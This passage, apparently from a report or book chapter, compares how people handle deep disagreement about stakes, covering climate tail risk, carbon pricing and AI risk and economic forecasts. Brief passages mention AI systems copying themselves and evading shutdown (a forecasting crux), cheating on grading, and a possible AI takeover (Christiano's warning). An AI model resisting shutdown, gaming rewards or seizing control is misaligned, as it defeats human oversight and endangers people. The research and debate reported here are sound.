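The estimates so far describe probable outcomes. The Harvard economist Martin Weitzman thought that improbable ones might matter more. *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2009) begins with *climate sensitivity*, the eventual warming from a doubling of CO2 in the air. In 2007 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, had put it at about 3°C but could not exclude values well above 4.5°C. Weitzman averaged the upper ends of 22 studies and took the chance of a value above 7°C to be 5%, and of one above 10°C to be 1%.

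Then he allowed for greenhouse gases that escape from thawing soils as the planet warms. Without any feedback, doubling CO2 would warm the planet by about 1.2°C. With a feedback of strength f, the warming becomes

S = 1.2/(1 − f).

Weitzman used an estimate from earlier research that these soils add 0.067 to f. This raises sensitivity to 3.6°C if it would otherwise be 3°C, but to 22.6°C if it would otherwise be 10°C. He estimated a 5% chance of more than 10°C of warming and a 1% chance of more than 20°C about two centuries from now, and admitted that the figures were crude.

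Weitzman's *dismal theorem* shows why the crudeness itself is a problem. Worse disasters are less likely, but they make whatever people have left more valuable to them. If economists knew exactly how widely the possible outcomes were spread, and the spread followed a bell curve, the probabilities would shrink fast enough to keep the expected loss finite. In practice, they must infer the spread from limited evidence. Allowing for errors in that inference makes the probabilities of extreme outcomes shrink more slowly, which statisticians call a *fat tail*. In his model, they shrink so slowly that the expected value of one more dollar in the future is infinite for any finite amount of evidence.

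In a simplified version from Nordhaus (2010), *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, each further halving of world consumption is 16 times less likely than the one before. If η is 2, an extra dollar is worth four times as much after each halving, so each step adds a quarter of what the previous step added and the total is finite. If η is 5, the dollar is worth 32 times as much after each halving, so each step adds twice as much as the last and the total grows without limit.

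Weitzman thought society should pay only a finite amount, so he put a floor under consumption and tied it to the value society places on its own survival. If η is 2, the floor is about 1% of today's consumption when that value is 100 times annual consumption, and 0.1% when it is 1,000 times. This makes the answer finite, but it depends mostly on the level of the floor, which nobody knows. In his view, a cap on climate sensitivity has the same problem, because nobody knows how bad the damage would be at the cap.

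Nordhaus accepted the theorem's mathematics but disputed its assumptions. He argued that a society that thought zero consumption infinitely bad would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid with a one in 10^1,000,000 chance of striking, and that no real society behaves like that. He also argued that the theorem leaves out policy, and that the worst outcomes would have no bearing on what to do if nothing could prevent them.

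He thought the evidence pointed to thinner tails, too. Averaging the upper ends of separate studies exaggerates the extremes, because combining independent studies should narrow the range. He calculated from 400,000 years of Antarctic ice that climate sensitivity could hardly exceed about 11°C. He also examined how far output had fallen in 188 countries over ten-year periods between 1950 and 2007. Output fell by more than half in 1.1% of the records, and the frequency dropped fairly quickly for larger falls. Tails like these would produce an infinite loss only if η were at least 4, and 2 is a more usual value. His estimates for the very worst collapses imply a fatter tail, which lowers that threshold to nearer 3.3.

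The economic history is weak evidence about a global catastrophe. When Liberia's economy collapsed, the rest of the world went on trading and sending aid, but a world 10°C hotter would have no unaffected countries to do so. The ice-core limit rules out an infinite loss but not a disastrous one. Later climate science has done more to weaken Weitzman's numbers. In 2021 the IPCC narrowed the very likely range for climate sensitivity to between 2°C and 5°C, which leaves about a 5% chance that it exceeds 5°C, rather than the 7°C Weitzman used. His broader point still holds, because leaving the tail out of a cost-benefit analysis means assuming an answer to the question that most divides the parties.

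### From $50 a tonne to no figure

In a 2008 case about fuel-economy standards, a federal appeals court ruled that the government could not treat the benefit of lower carbon emissions as zero just because it was uncertain, so US agencies needed an estimate. The Obama administration then set up a working group to produce one for all agencies. The figures in the table come from the Congressional Research Service and are not adjusted to a common year's dollars.

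| Administration | Cost per tonne | Discount rate | Whose losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obama, 2010 | $50 | 2.5% | World |
| First Trump, 2019 | $1 to $8 | 7% to 3% | United States |
| Biden, 2021 | $89 | 2.5% | World |
| Biden, 2023 | $140 to $380 | 2.5% to 1.5% | World |
| Second Trump, 2025 | None | – | – |

All the Obama and Biden figures are for emissions in 2030, but people usually quote the figures for emissions in 2020. For 2020, Biden's interim estimate was $51, according to Mondaq's *The Social Cost of Greenhouse Gas Emissions*, and the estimate that replaced it was $190. The interim estimate uses a discount rate of 3%, and its replacement uses 2%.

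The first Trump administration used models similar to Obama's but got a far lower damage estimate because it left out losses abroad and used higher discount rates. Raising the rate from 3% to 7% was enough to divide the estimate by eight. Biden's officials reversed both choices, and their new estimate, in EPA's *Report on the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2023), also drew on better science. With the rate held at 2.5%, the estimate rose from $89 to $140, a factor of 1.6, and part of that increase came from a new way of discounting. Lowering the rate from 2.5% to 1.5% multiplied the estimate by another 2.7.

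Whether to count foreign losses is partly a moral question and partly a factual one. If American cuts persuade other countries to cut too, a global figure may serve American interests, though sceptics doubt that other countries would fully reciprocate. Whoever is right, agencies could defend or scrap a rule by changing two assumptions. For example, a rule that cuts emissions at a cost of $95 a tonne fails a cost-benefit test if the damage estimate is $89 a tonne, but passes if it is $140.

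On his first day back in office, in January 2025, Trump disbanded the working group again. In May, Jeffrey Clark, the White House official in charge of reviewing regulations, told agencies in *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154* (Clark, 2025) to consider emissions only as far as the law plainly required. Even if a court made them count tonnes of emissions, they should not convert the tonnes into dollars. He listed eight kinds of uncertainty, including discount rates, future population and whether human emissions were changing the climate at all. Chemnick (2025), in *White House bars agencies from using social cost of carbon*, reported that the guidance revoked the $190 figure.

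Clark argued that uncertain dollar figures mislead people when officials set them beside firmer ones. Most of the uncertainties he listed are real. But if an analysis adds up a rule's costs in dollars and leaves out climate damage, that damage counts as zero in the total, which is harder to defend than almost any number in the table. Michael Greenstone, a University of Chicago economist who helped create the official estimate, told Lisa Friedman that "feelings, not facts" would now guide policy.

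The next step, in February 2026, was EPA's repeal of its 2009 *endangerment finding*, the formal determination that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare. The finding had obliged EPA to regulate emissions from vehicles and supported its rules for other sources. EPA did not need a damage estimate to repeal it, because its main argument was that the Clean Air Act had never authorized it to regulate vehicles for the sake of the global climate. The dispute shifted from the size of the danger to the wording of a statute, and evidence about warming cannot settle that question.

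The repeal also affects air quality, because engines and power plants that emit CO2 also emit soot and other pollutants. Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* estimates that ending the standards for cars and power plants would cause about $780 billion in harm from dirtier air, on top of the lost climate benefits. EPA said the repeal would save Americans more than $1.3 trillion. Even an official who gave climate damage no weight would have a large health cost to compare with those savings.

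Opponents filed the first lawsuit on 18 February, and dozens of others joined. *Endangerment Finding Litigation Update* (Menton, 2026), a commentary by a supporter of the repeal, reports that the federal appeals court in Washington set deadlines in April for preliminary motions only. One of these motions asked the court to suspend the repeal. In June, environmental and health groups also sued over the procedure EPA had followed, according to *EPA faces lawsuit over endangerment repeal process* (Chemnick, 2026). By mid-August the court had neither decided the motions nor scheduled the main arguments, according to *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (2026) on Watts Up With That?, a website that opposes climate regulation. Menton suspects the judges of stalling until a new president can reverse the policy in 2029. There are innocent explanations for the delay, but he is right that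 the timing matters, because a Supreme Court ruling would bind the next administration in a way that a new estimate would not.

### Britain's carbon budgets

Britain stopped using the social cost of carbon in 2009. Parliament had passed the Climate Change Act the year before, with only a handful of votes against. Under the Act, the government sets a legal limit, called a *carbon budget*, on the country's total emissions for each five-year period, about twelve years ahead. An independent Climate Change Committee recommends each budget, and ministers who set a different level must explain why. Since 2019 the budgets have had to lead to net zero emissions by 2050.

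Officials still need a price for emissions when they compare, say, a new road with a railway, and they derive it from the target. They rank the ways of cutting emissions from cheapest to most expensive, count down the list until the cuts meet the budget, and use the cost per tonne of the last measure as the price. In 2021 this method gave £241 a tonne for emissions in 2020, rising to £378 in 2050, with a range of 50% either side. Engineers can check such figures against the price of heat pumps and wind farms. The method doesn't require anyone to know what a tonne of CO2 will do to harvests in 2200, and the discount rate matters much less.

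People still disagree about climate damage, and their views on it determine how strict a target they will accept. But Parliament has to deal with that disagreement only once every few years, instead of in every regulation. This arrangement worked for most of two decades. Britain met its first three carbon budgets, and its emissions are now about half their 1990 level, though the 2008 recession and the decline of coal made the early budgets easier to meet. Courts can also enforce the law, to some extent, against governments that adopt a target and then neglect it. The High Court ruled in 2022 and again in 2024 that ministers' plans for meeting the budgets were unlawful.

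The agreement between the parties has since broken down. In February 2025 the committee recommended a seventh budget, for 2038 to 2042, that would put emissions on course for an 87% cut by 2040. That October the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised to repeal the Act, which her party had supported in 2008 and strengthened in 2019. Reform UK, then leading in the polls, also wanted to abandon net zero. Both parties talk mostly about energy bills. A target-based price makes the cost of climate policy easy to see but leaves the benefit unstated, so it is hard to defend when someone questions the target.

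### Emissions caps

A *cap-and-trade* scheme also needs no official price. The government issues a fixed number of permits, each allowing one tonne of emissions, and companies trade them. A factory that can cut emissions cheaply does so and sells its spare permits to one that can't. If cutting emissions turns out easier than expected, the permit price falls without anyone revising a model.

The European Union has run the largest carbon market among rich countries since 2005. By 2024, emissions from the power stations and factories it covers had fallen by about half, partly because of subsidies for renewable energy. Expanding it has been harder. In November 2025, EU governments agreed to cut emissions by 90% by 2040, but they let countries meet up to five percentage points of that with foreign credits and postponed a second market, for heating and road fuel, from 2027 to 2028. Several governments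 feared how voters would react to fuel prices.

Some American states have their own emissions caps, which do not depend on the federal damage estimate. In April 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to act against state climate laws and singled out California's cap. California responded in September by extending it to 2045. In November, however, Pennsylvania's governor gave up a planned cap on power-station emissions to end a budget dispute.

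California also sells extra permits at a fixed maximum price, which is the feature that best accommodates people with different damage estimates. Someone who expects little harm from warming knows the policy can't cost more than that price per tonne, and someone who expects a catastrophe gets a firm limit on emissions as long as the price stays below the maximum. They must still negotiate the maximum price and the emissions limit.

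### Pledges under the Paris Agreement

In the Paris Agreement of 2015, nearly 200 governments agreed to hold warming well below 2°C and to try for 1.5°C. They did not have to agree on a damage estimate, and could not have done so. Each country decides how much to cut, reports on its progress, and submits a new pledge every five years, which is supposed to be stronger than the last. A collective review, which first took place in 2023, compares the pledges with the temperature goal. Countries are legally bound to submit pledges but not to meet them, and a country that falls short faces no penalty. The Montreal Protocol, by contrast, had trade limits and cuts that bound even the members that voted against them.

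Such loose terms let countries with very different estimates join, but also allow them to do little. Only about a dozen met the February 2025 deadline for new pledges, though more than 100 had submitted one by the end of that year's climate conference in Brazil. The UN Environment Programme calculated in November 2025 that the world would warm by 2.3°C to 2.5°C this century if countries kept their pledges, and by 2.8°C under their existing policies. Ten years earlier it had expected 3°C to 3.5°C. Cheap solar panels and batteries explain part of the improvement, but it is hard to say how much the pledges contributed.

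The United States left the Paris Agreement for the second time in January 2026. That month Trump also ordered its withdrawal from the 1992 climate convention, under which the agreement was made. Biden was able to rejoin Paris in a month in 2021 because he treated it as an executive agreement that needed no Senate vote. But the Senate approved the 1992 convention, and lawyers disagree about whether a later president could rejoin it without a new vote.

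## How far apart expectations about AI are, and why they stay apart

Most of the gap between Stern's and Nordhaus's valuations of climate damage comes from two inputs, which anyone can change to see the effect. The disagreement about artificial intelligence has no such simple explanation. Over eight weeks in April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, held a debate among 22 people who disagreed about how likely AI was to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned participants' median fell from 25% to 20%.

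### Eight weeks of argument

Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, call their project an *adversarial collaboration*, in which opponents learn to state each other's views fairly, then try to agree on what evidence would change their minds. In the project, "existential catastrophe" meant human extinction or a collapse that kept either the population below one million or world output below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years.

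Nine of the 11 sceptics were *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records of accurate prediction. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, had recommended many of them. The institute picked people because they disagreed, so the 167-fold gap between the final medians is wider than usual. In the institute's larger 2022 tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3% and the median superforecaster at 0.38%, a factor of eight.

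The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the typical concerned participant spent 31. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs, but three of the six said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take notice of AI after the release of GPT-4. Little of the change came from the arguments, which is not unusual for adversarial collaboration. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had tried the method reported some change of belief, 24% reported none, and most of the rest said it was complicated.

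The final estimates ran from 0.0001% to 2% among the sceptics and from 2.4% to 55% among the concerned. The most worried sceptic almost agreed with the least worried member of the other group, while the sceptics' own estimates differed by up to a factor of 20,000. Very small probabilities are hard to express, and answers can depend heavily on the form of the question. In another of the institute's surveys, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages, but one in 15 million when they answered in the form "one in X" and saw examples such as the chance of a lightning strike. Practised forecasters are probably less easily swayed, but it would be unwise to read much into the difference between 0.01% and 0.0001%.

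Rosenberg and colleagues tested four explanations for the disagreement.

| Possible explanation | Finding |
|---|---|
| The groups had not engaged with each other's arguments | Unlikely, since each could summarise the other's case well |
| They expected different events by 2030 | Accounts for little of the gap |
| They expected different events in the long run | Accounts for much of it |
| They had different views of how the world works | Often lay behind the other differences |

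### Why no event by 2030 would settle it

Participants and researchers came up with about 250 possible *cruxes*, questions whose answers would change someone's estimate. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Finding these abilities would worry sceptics who had found the theoretical arguments unconvincing. If nobody found them, the concerned group would relax a little, because AI would have progressed for years without showing them. For the median pair of opponents, learning the answer would shrink the gap by an expected 5% or so, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.48.

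The effect is small because an estimate already takes the possible answers into account. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a concerned participant at 25% who sees a 20% chance of some reassuring event. The participant's estimate would fall to 6.2% if it happened and rise to 29.7% if it did not, and these average out to the present figure:

0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%.

A sceptic whose estimate is 1% might likewise see a 20% chance of an alarming event that would raise it to 3.4%. If the event didn't happen, the estimate would drop to 0.4%. The two people would nearly agree if both events happened, but the chance of both is only 4% if the events are independent.

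Different evidence would also have swayed the two groups. Progress in *alignment*, the attempt to make AI systems pursue what people intend, would have mattered most to the concerned group. New lethal technologies and AI systems that visibly sought power mattered more to the sceptics. Near-term economic effects, which dominate much public argument about AI, would not have swayed either group much. Both groups cared whether their own peers would change their minds by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues think people would mostly treat such a change as a sign that important evidence had appeared, though their response could also be conformity.

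### Agreement over a thousand years

Both the sceptics and the concerned group thought AI would probably outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, counting only mental work. The sceptics' median probability was 90%, and the concerned group's was 88%. They disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median date was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

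The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group a 40% chance, that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or leave people with very low well-being within the next thousand years. Some of this near-agreement comes from counting more kinds of disaster. The gap also narrows for forecasts up to 2100 if the question is whether AI will kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period. The medians for that question were 1% and 32%, a factor of 32 instead of 167.

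A 1% chance is enough for the $100 billion precaution described earlier to break even. One sceptic wrote that governments should respond to a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying in the same way as to a 25% chance, because both were far too high. That person could disagree with others about the probability without disagreeing about policy. The expected timing still matters, though. Someone who expects most of the danger after 2100 has time for ten years of research first, while someone who expects it around 2045 may not.

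The two groups based their dates on different precedents. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the arrival of humans on most continents, after which many large mammals died out. The concerned group also put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps. The Forecasting Research Institute leaves open whether they trust such arguments in other debates too. If they trust them only about AI, it looks like special pleading.

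CSET's point about ignorance also helps explain why people can look at the same evidence and give very different numbers. A sceptic may see no proof of danger while a worried researcher sees no proof of safety, and both could be describing the evidence accurately.

### Scoring the forecasts

These estimates are from 2023, although a journal version of the study appeared in *Risk Analysis* in 2025. Most of the crux questions will not have answers until 2030, but some questions from the 2022 tournament already have them. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers 38 of these, including four on AI. On average, superforecasters had given a 9.7% probability to the AI progress that occurred, and experts had given it 24.6%. The biggest surprise was AI reaching gold-medal standard in July 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school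 students. Superforecasters had given that a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%.

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more so. The four results support odds closer to four to one in favour of the experts' view of AI progress. The odds would be about 64 to 1 if the results were independent, but unexpectedly good language models explain most of them. These odds are about how fast AI improves, not whether it will kill anyone. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and a person's accuracy had no clear relation to their estimate of existential risk.

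One-year forecasts have done better. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for a set of extremely hard mathematics problems was 40%, and the best result was 40.7%. On simple computer tasks, the forecast was 60% and the result was 72.6%. The largest miss was on a hacking test, where the median forecast was 20 points too low.

### From 1% in a decade to 32% a year

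Estimates of AI's economic effect vary as widely as estimates of its danger. At the low end, the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu calculates in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* that AI will raise total factor productivity (the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital) by at most 0.66% over ten years. He multiplies the share of the economy's tasks that AI affects by the average cost saving on each. If AI cut the cost of 4.7% of tasks by 14%, productivity would rise by about 0.66%. MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI* reports that he expects GDP to rise by 1.1% to 1.6% over the same period.

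The multiplication works as long as AI mainly makes existing tasks cheaper, but it leaves out faster scientific discovery. It also depends on an estimate of how many tasks AI can do, which Acemoglu took from early studies. The result could therefore be right for the AI of 2024 but far too low for later systems.

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) uses one model with three sets of assumptions. AI makes US GDP 1.6% higher by 2030 in the modest scenario, 8.3% higher in the substantial one and 32% higher in the extreme one. In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, growth reaches 15% a year and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. The researchers attach no probabilities to the scenarios. They also surveyed 10,980 American adults, whose median answers about AI's abilities and use produced results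 close to the substantial scenario. The paper's publisher belongs to Anthropic, an AI company with an interest in how large people think the effects will be, but the paper's range includes estimates as low as Acemoglu's.

Their model shows why small differences in assumptions can produce huge differences in growth. Tasks depend on one another: a hospital with free paperwork still needs surgeons. Korinek and colleagues assume that when one task becomes 1% cheaper relative to the others, people use only about 0.5% more of it. Suppose that AI made a share *a* of all tasks free and that workers moved to the remaining ones. With that assumption, and nothing else changing, output would be multiplied by

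1/(1 − a)².

| Share of tasks that become free | Output multiplied by |
|---|---|
| 5% | 1.1 |
| 50% | 4 |
| 95% | 400 |
| 99% | 10,000 |

Real gains would be smaller and slower, since AI isn't free and businesses take time to adopt it. But the forecasts of two economists who agree that AI will do most tasks can still differ by orders of magnitude if they disagree about whether it will do the last few.

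If AI can do every task, including research and building machines, the limit disappears. People can then invest the output in more machines, which do more work and make more discoveries, raising output again. Economists call the result *explosive growth*. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu gave it roughly even odds by 2100 if someone builds AI that can broadly replace human labour. Korinek and colleagues' model can't produce explosive growth, because it assumes that physical tasks still hold back research and omits some of the feedback between research and automation.

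### What economists expect

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked economists how much AI would improve by the end of 2030 and how it would affect the American economy. The survey described three scenarios. In the slow one, AI is a useful assistant that can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. In the moderate one, it can do almost all such jobs that take five days. In the rapid one, it surpasses humans at most mental and physical tasks. On average, the economists gave the slow scenario a 39% chance, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%.

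The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports a median forecast of 2.5% annual economic growth for both the late 2020s and the late 2040s. Even if AI advanced rapidly, the forecasters expected growth of only 3.5% by 2050. In that case, they also expected the share of adults in the labour force to fall from about 62% to 55%, and the richest tenth of households to hold 80% of the country's wealth. They often pointed out that electricity and computers took decades to raise productivity. They also mentioned shortages of power and chips, an ageing population and trade wars.

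One participant who disagreed, a blogger who answered as a superforecaster, predicts in Bayesian Investor's *FRI's Forecast of AI Impacts* (2026) that growth will average 32% a year from 2030 to 2050, limited by how fast factories can build robots. At that rate, the American economy would reach about 260 times its starting size after twenty years, compared with 1.6 times at 2.5% growth.

| Estimate | US growth per year |
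|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.1 to 0.2 points more than without AI |
| Economists, overall | 2.5% |
| Economists, rapid progress | 3.5% by 2050 |
| AI experts, rapid progress | 5.3% by 2050 |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme scenario | 15% by 2030 |
| Bayesian Investor | 32% from 2030 to 2050 |

### Disagreement about AI or about economics

The economist Tom Cunningham argued in 2025 that people disagree about growth because they disagree about how capable AI will become. Karger and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion by breaking down the variance, or spread, in economists' forecasts of growth by 2030. Each economist's own uncertainty accounted for over 80% of it. Differences over how much growth a given AI scenario would bring accounted for 16.1%, and differences over which scenario was likely for only 0.3%.

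The last figure is so small because the economists typically expected rapid progress in AI to add only about one point to growth, which would be 3.3% by 2030 in the rapid scenario and about 2.3% otherwise. A quarter of them gave rapid progress a chance of 6.7% or less, and a quarter gave it 20% or more. By a rough calculation, moving from 6.7% to 20% adds only 0.13 points to expected growth. If rapid progress brought growth of 32%, as the blogger's forecast suggests it might, the same move would add about four points. So Cunningham could still be right about a wider group that included believers in explosive growth.

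Critics have also objected to the survey's scenarios. Each one combines research, programming, creative work and robotics, so two people who choose "rapid" may be imagining different AI systems. Karger and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that some apparent disagreement about economics could be disagreement about AI. Some critics thought even the slow scenario was too ambitious, since it includes robots that unload dishwashers in some homes, and respondents could not choose less progress than that. The fastest scenario, "rapid", covers everything from excellent AI workers to a superintelligence.

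LEAP, a related survey by the institute, asked experts what share of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030, but the institute first reported the answers as probabilities. Someone who thinks rapid progress has a 51% chance, and that everyone would recognise it if it happened, has no obvious way to answer that question. After complaints, the institute corrected the wording. According to a comment on *Introducing LEAP* (2025), the average expert expected 23% of the panel to choose "rapid".

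The blogger Bayesian Investor argues that over periods longer than ten years, the spread of AI can't be separated from its abilities, because a capable enough AI could start and run new companies instead of waiting for old ones to adopt it. He or she also doubts that the sample of AI experts was typical. Only 30 people took part from a list of 2,209 in the AI industry, and those who expected the most from AI may have been too busy to answer.

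### Two causal models

The same disagreement appears in how *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* describe AI changing the world. In *AI 2027*, AI companies automate programming and then AI research. Better AI speeds up the research, which produces still better AI, until the systems surpass people at everything and begin to transform the physical economy. In *AI as Normal Technology*, it takes years to turn a new method into a reliable product, and years more for companies to reorganise their work around it, however fast research advances.

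*AI as Normal Technology* and *AI 2027* agree that, for now, when AI takes over one part of a job, the parts it can't do limit how fast the work gets done. They disagree about whether AI companies can remove the last of these bottlenecks through work on their own computers. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, say that *strong AGI*, their term for AI that can do virtually everything as well as the best humans, would need long practice in the real world. They expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least another 50 years. In November 2025, three of the people who wrote *AI 2027* gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for strong AGI.

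According to Asterisk, some members of the two groups spent two days at a workshop in July 2025 looking for a strongly held disagreement about the next few years and did not find one. This fits the result of the adversarial collaboration. If both groups expect much the same events until AI can do nearly everything, evidence of which group is right may arrive only when there is little time left to use it.

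### The shared forecasts a year later

The joint essay from the workshop included several forecasts that both groups accepted. The table compares four of them with events up to December 2026.

| Shared forecast, November 2025 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI might beat human experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028 | On course or early |
| In early 2029, AI will still be unable to discover new science independently | Overtaken in mathematics |
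| At the end of 2029, AI might still be unreliable at simple errands | Still plausible |
| In early 2029, people will still do most jobs and the world will look much as it did | Still plausible |

The forecast about science looked safer when it was made than it does now. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The company's AI, Claude, had helped to find the proof, as Understanding AI reported that month in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. Alpöge guided the early work, so it is debatable whether Claude acted "independently". But the proof was one of many. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), the LessWrong writer djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as solved within six months, during a wave of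 AI results.

Mathematics is the easiest field for a discovery of this kind, because a computer can check each step of a proof and an AI can practise without waiting for the outside world. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that their argument was about the outside world, where a new drug has to go through trials however quickly an AI designs it. Their model still stands, but one of their forecasts has failed more than two years before it was due to expire.

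The forecast has held up better on reliability. In *Humanity's First Exam* (November 2026), Kelly and colleagues at Google tested 18 models on questions that are easy for people. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try but averaged 86% when they had to be right every time, including on close variants of the questions. The economy also looks fairly ordinary so far. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour was 2.1% higher than a year earlier, with growth at the low end of its range over the previous two years. *AI as Normal Technology* would predict this, but *AI 2027* doesn't predict a sharp change before strong AGI either.

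Paul Christiano, who made the Dyson sphere forecast for 2030, told an audience in Toronto in November 2026 that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". According to Forbes Australia's report on the Hinton Lectures (November 2026), he worries that training rewards AI systems for high scores instead of real help, and that the systems are learning to cheat on the grading. The quoted warning doesn't include a probability, and a takeover would not necessarily mean extinction. But the three years end in November 2029, before most of the adversarial collaboration's questions have answers, so if he is right, a government that waits for those answers will wait too long.

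### What they would do now

Beyond audits and whistleblower protection, both groups agreed in the joint essay that alignment is unsolved and that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned. They opposed giving current AI autonomous control of data centres, nuclear weapons or government decisions. They wanted developers to disclose their safety measures and governments to hire people who understand the technology. They also agreed that AI companies must not automate their own research in secret, because a sudden jump in capability could then catch everyone else unprepared.

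These measures impose a small burden compared with the harm they might prevent, and most are useful even if AI changes little, since companies can mislead customers about ordinary products too. The two sides would disagree again over harder choices. *AI 2027* argues that other safeguards will fail once AI is far more capable than people, and so treats solving alignment as essential, while Narayanan and Kapoor put more weight on those other safeguards. Both sides had accepted that strong AGI within the decade would not be normal, but Asterisk records no agreement on what a government should do if it arrived.

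### Is the argument really about power?

*The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power*, a 2023 essay on the security technologist Bruce Schneier's website, offers a less flattering explanation, describing the debate as a contest over control, resources and accountability. Its "doomsayers" warn of extinction, its "reformers" fight present harms such as racist policing software, and its "warriors" talk about China and national security. If this fully explained the disagreement, people would want the same policies whichever estimate of the stakes they accepted.

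The essay points out that expensive safety rules can protect large AI companies from start-ups. That advantage doesn't depend on whether AI is dangerous, so some executives would probably support the rules even if they put the risk at 0.12% rather than 20%. American technology companies also lobbied to exempt general-purpose AI from the strictest European rules, which would be odd if they thought it might kill everyone. A company's support for a rule is therefore weak evidence of what its managers believe about the risk.

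The reformers would also keep their position, but for a different reason. A biased hiring program harms people now, and would still do so if the reformers raised their estimate of extinction risk. Reformers and doomsayers compete for politicians' attention, but a legislature could satisfy both, as the essay says.

Self-interest explains the forecasters' estimates less well. A superforecaster gains little by saying 0.12% instead of 2%. The concerned participants had more at stake. As a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary argued, their careers and sense of purpose may depend on the danger being real. That is a reason to check their arguments carefully, but it doesn't show that 20% is too high.

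The essay also relies on an estimate of how much warning people will get. It argues against letting talk of extinction crowd out present harms, citing the roboticist Rodney Brooks's view that existential dangers will not be sudden, so there will be time to change course. Christiano's three years would leave little time to do so. Anyone who accepted his forecast would have to rethink the essay's priorities, even if they shared its distrust of technology companies.

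The economists' survey offers a clearer case of people wanting different things. The public and the economists had the same median growth forecast, 2.5%, but 57.1% of the public supported a federal job guarantee, compared with 13.7% of the economists. The economists expected the guarantee to raise labour force participation more than any of the other five policies in the survey, so they did not reject it out of doubt that it would put people to work. Karger and colleagues conclude that wider economic and social considerations decided the economists' answer, and a better forecast of AI progress would probably not change it.

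## AI company structure: clauses that matter only if AI becomes enormous

The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic thought AI might remake the economy or endanger humanity. They needed billions of dollars from investors, many of whom probably expected something closer to a successful software business. Both companies accommodated these different expectations with *contingent clauses*, terms in a charter or contract that take effect only if the technology turns out to be extremely consequential. An investor who thinks that outcome very unlikely expects to give up little by signing.

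### What a profit cap costs an investor

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory. In March 2019 it created a "capped-profit" company that could take investors' money (OpenAI, 2019). The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and the nonprofit would own everything beyond that. OpenAI was trying to build *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), which its charter defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. It expected that success would create orders of magnitude more value than it would owe to investors and staff.

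TechCrunch pointed out that someone who invested $10 million would reach the cap only after earning $1 billion. It also reported fears that OpenAI would become much like any other AI start-up.

Suppose an investor puts in an amount I and sees a probability p of earning M times as much, where M is above the cap K. The cap then costs the investor, on average,

p(M − K)I.

Suppose two investors each put in $10 million. Both see a 10% chance of an ordinary success that returns 20 times their money. They disagree about the chance of an enormous success that would return 1,000 times their money if returns were uncapped.

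| | Low-estimate investor | High-estimate investor |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the enormous success | 0.01% | 10% |
| Expected return without the cap | $21 million | $1,020 million |
| Expected return with the cap | $20.1 million | $120 million |
| Expected cost of the cap | $0.9 million | $900 million |

The low-estimate investor loses about 4% of the expected return and should sign. The high-estimate investor loses 88% but still expects to make 12 times the original stake, and so should probably sign too. A founder who shares the higher estimate benefits most, because the nonprofit gains a claim that the founder values at $900 million and the low-estimate investor values at $0.9 million.

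The cap costs an investor this little only if they think enormous success is very unlikely. An investor who gave the enormous success a 0.1% chance would lose $9 million of an expected $30 million. Some early investors may also have had other reasons to accept the cap. OpenAI described its investors as "mission-aligned", and the early ones included Khosla Ventures and the charitable foundation of Reid Hoffman, who sat on the nonprofit's board.

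OpenAI loosened the cap before abolishing it. Under a rule change that became public in 2023, the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025. A cap of 100 times an investment would exceed 1,000 times after 13 years, so it might never affect the investors in the example if their returns came slowly.

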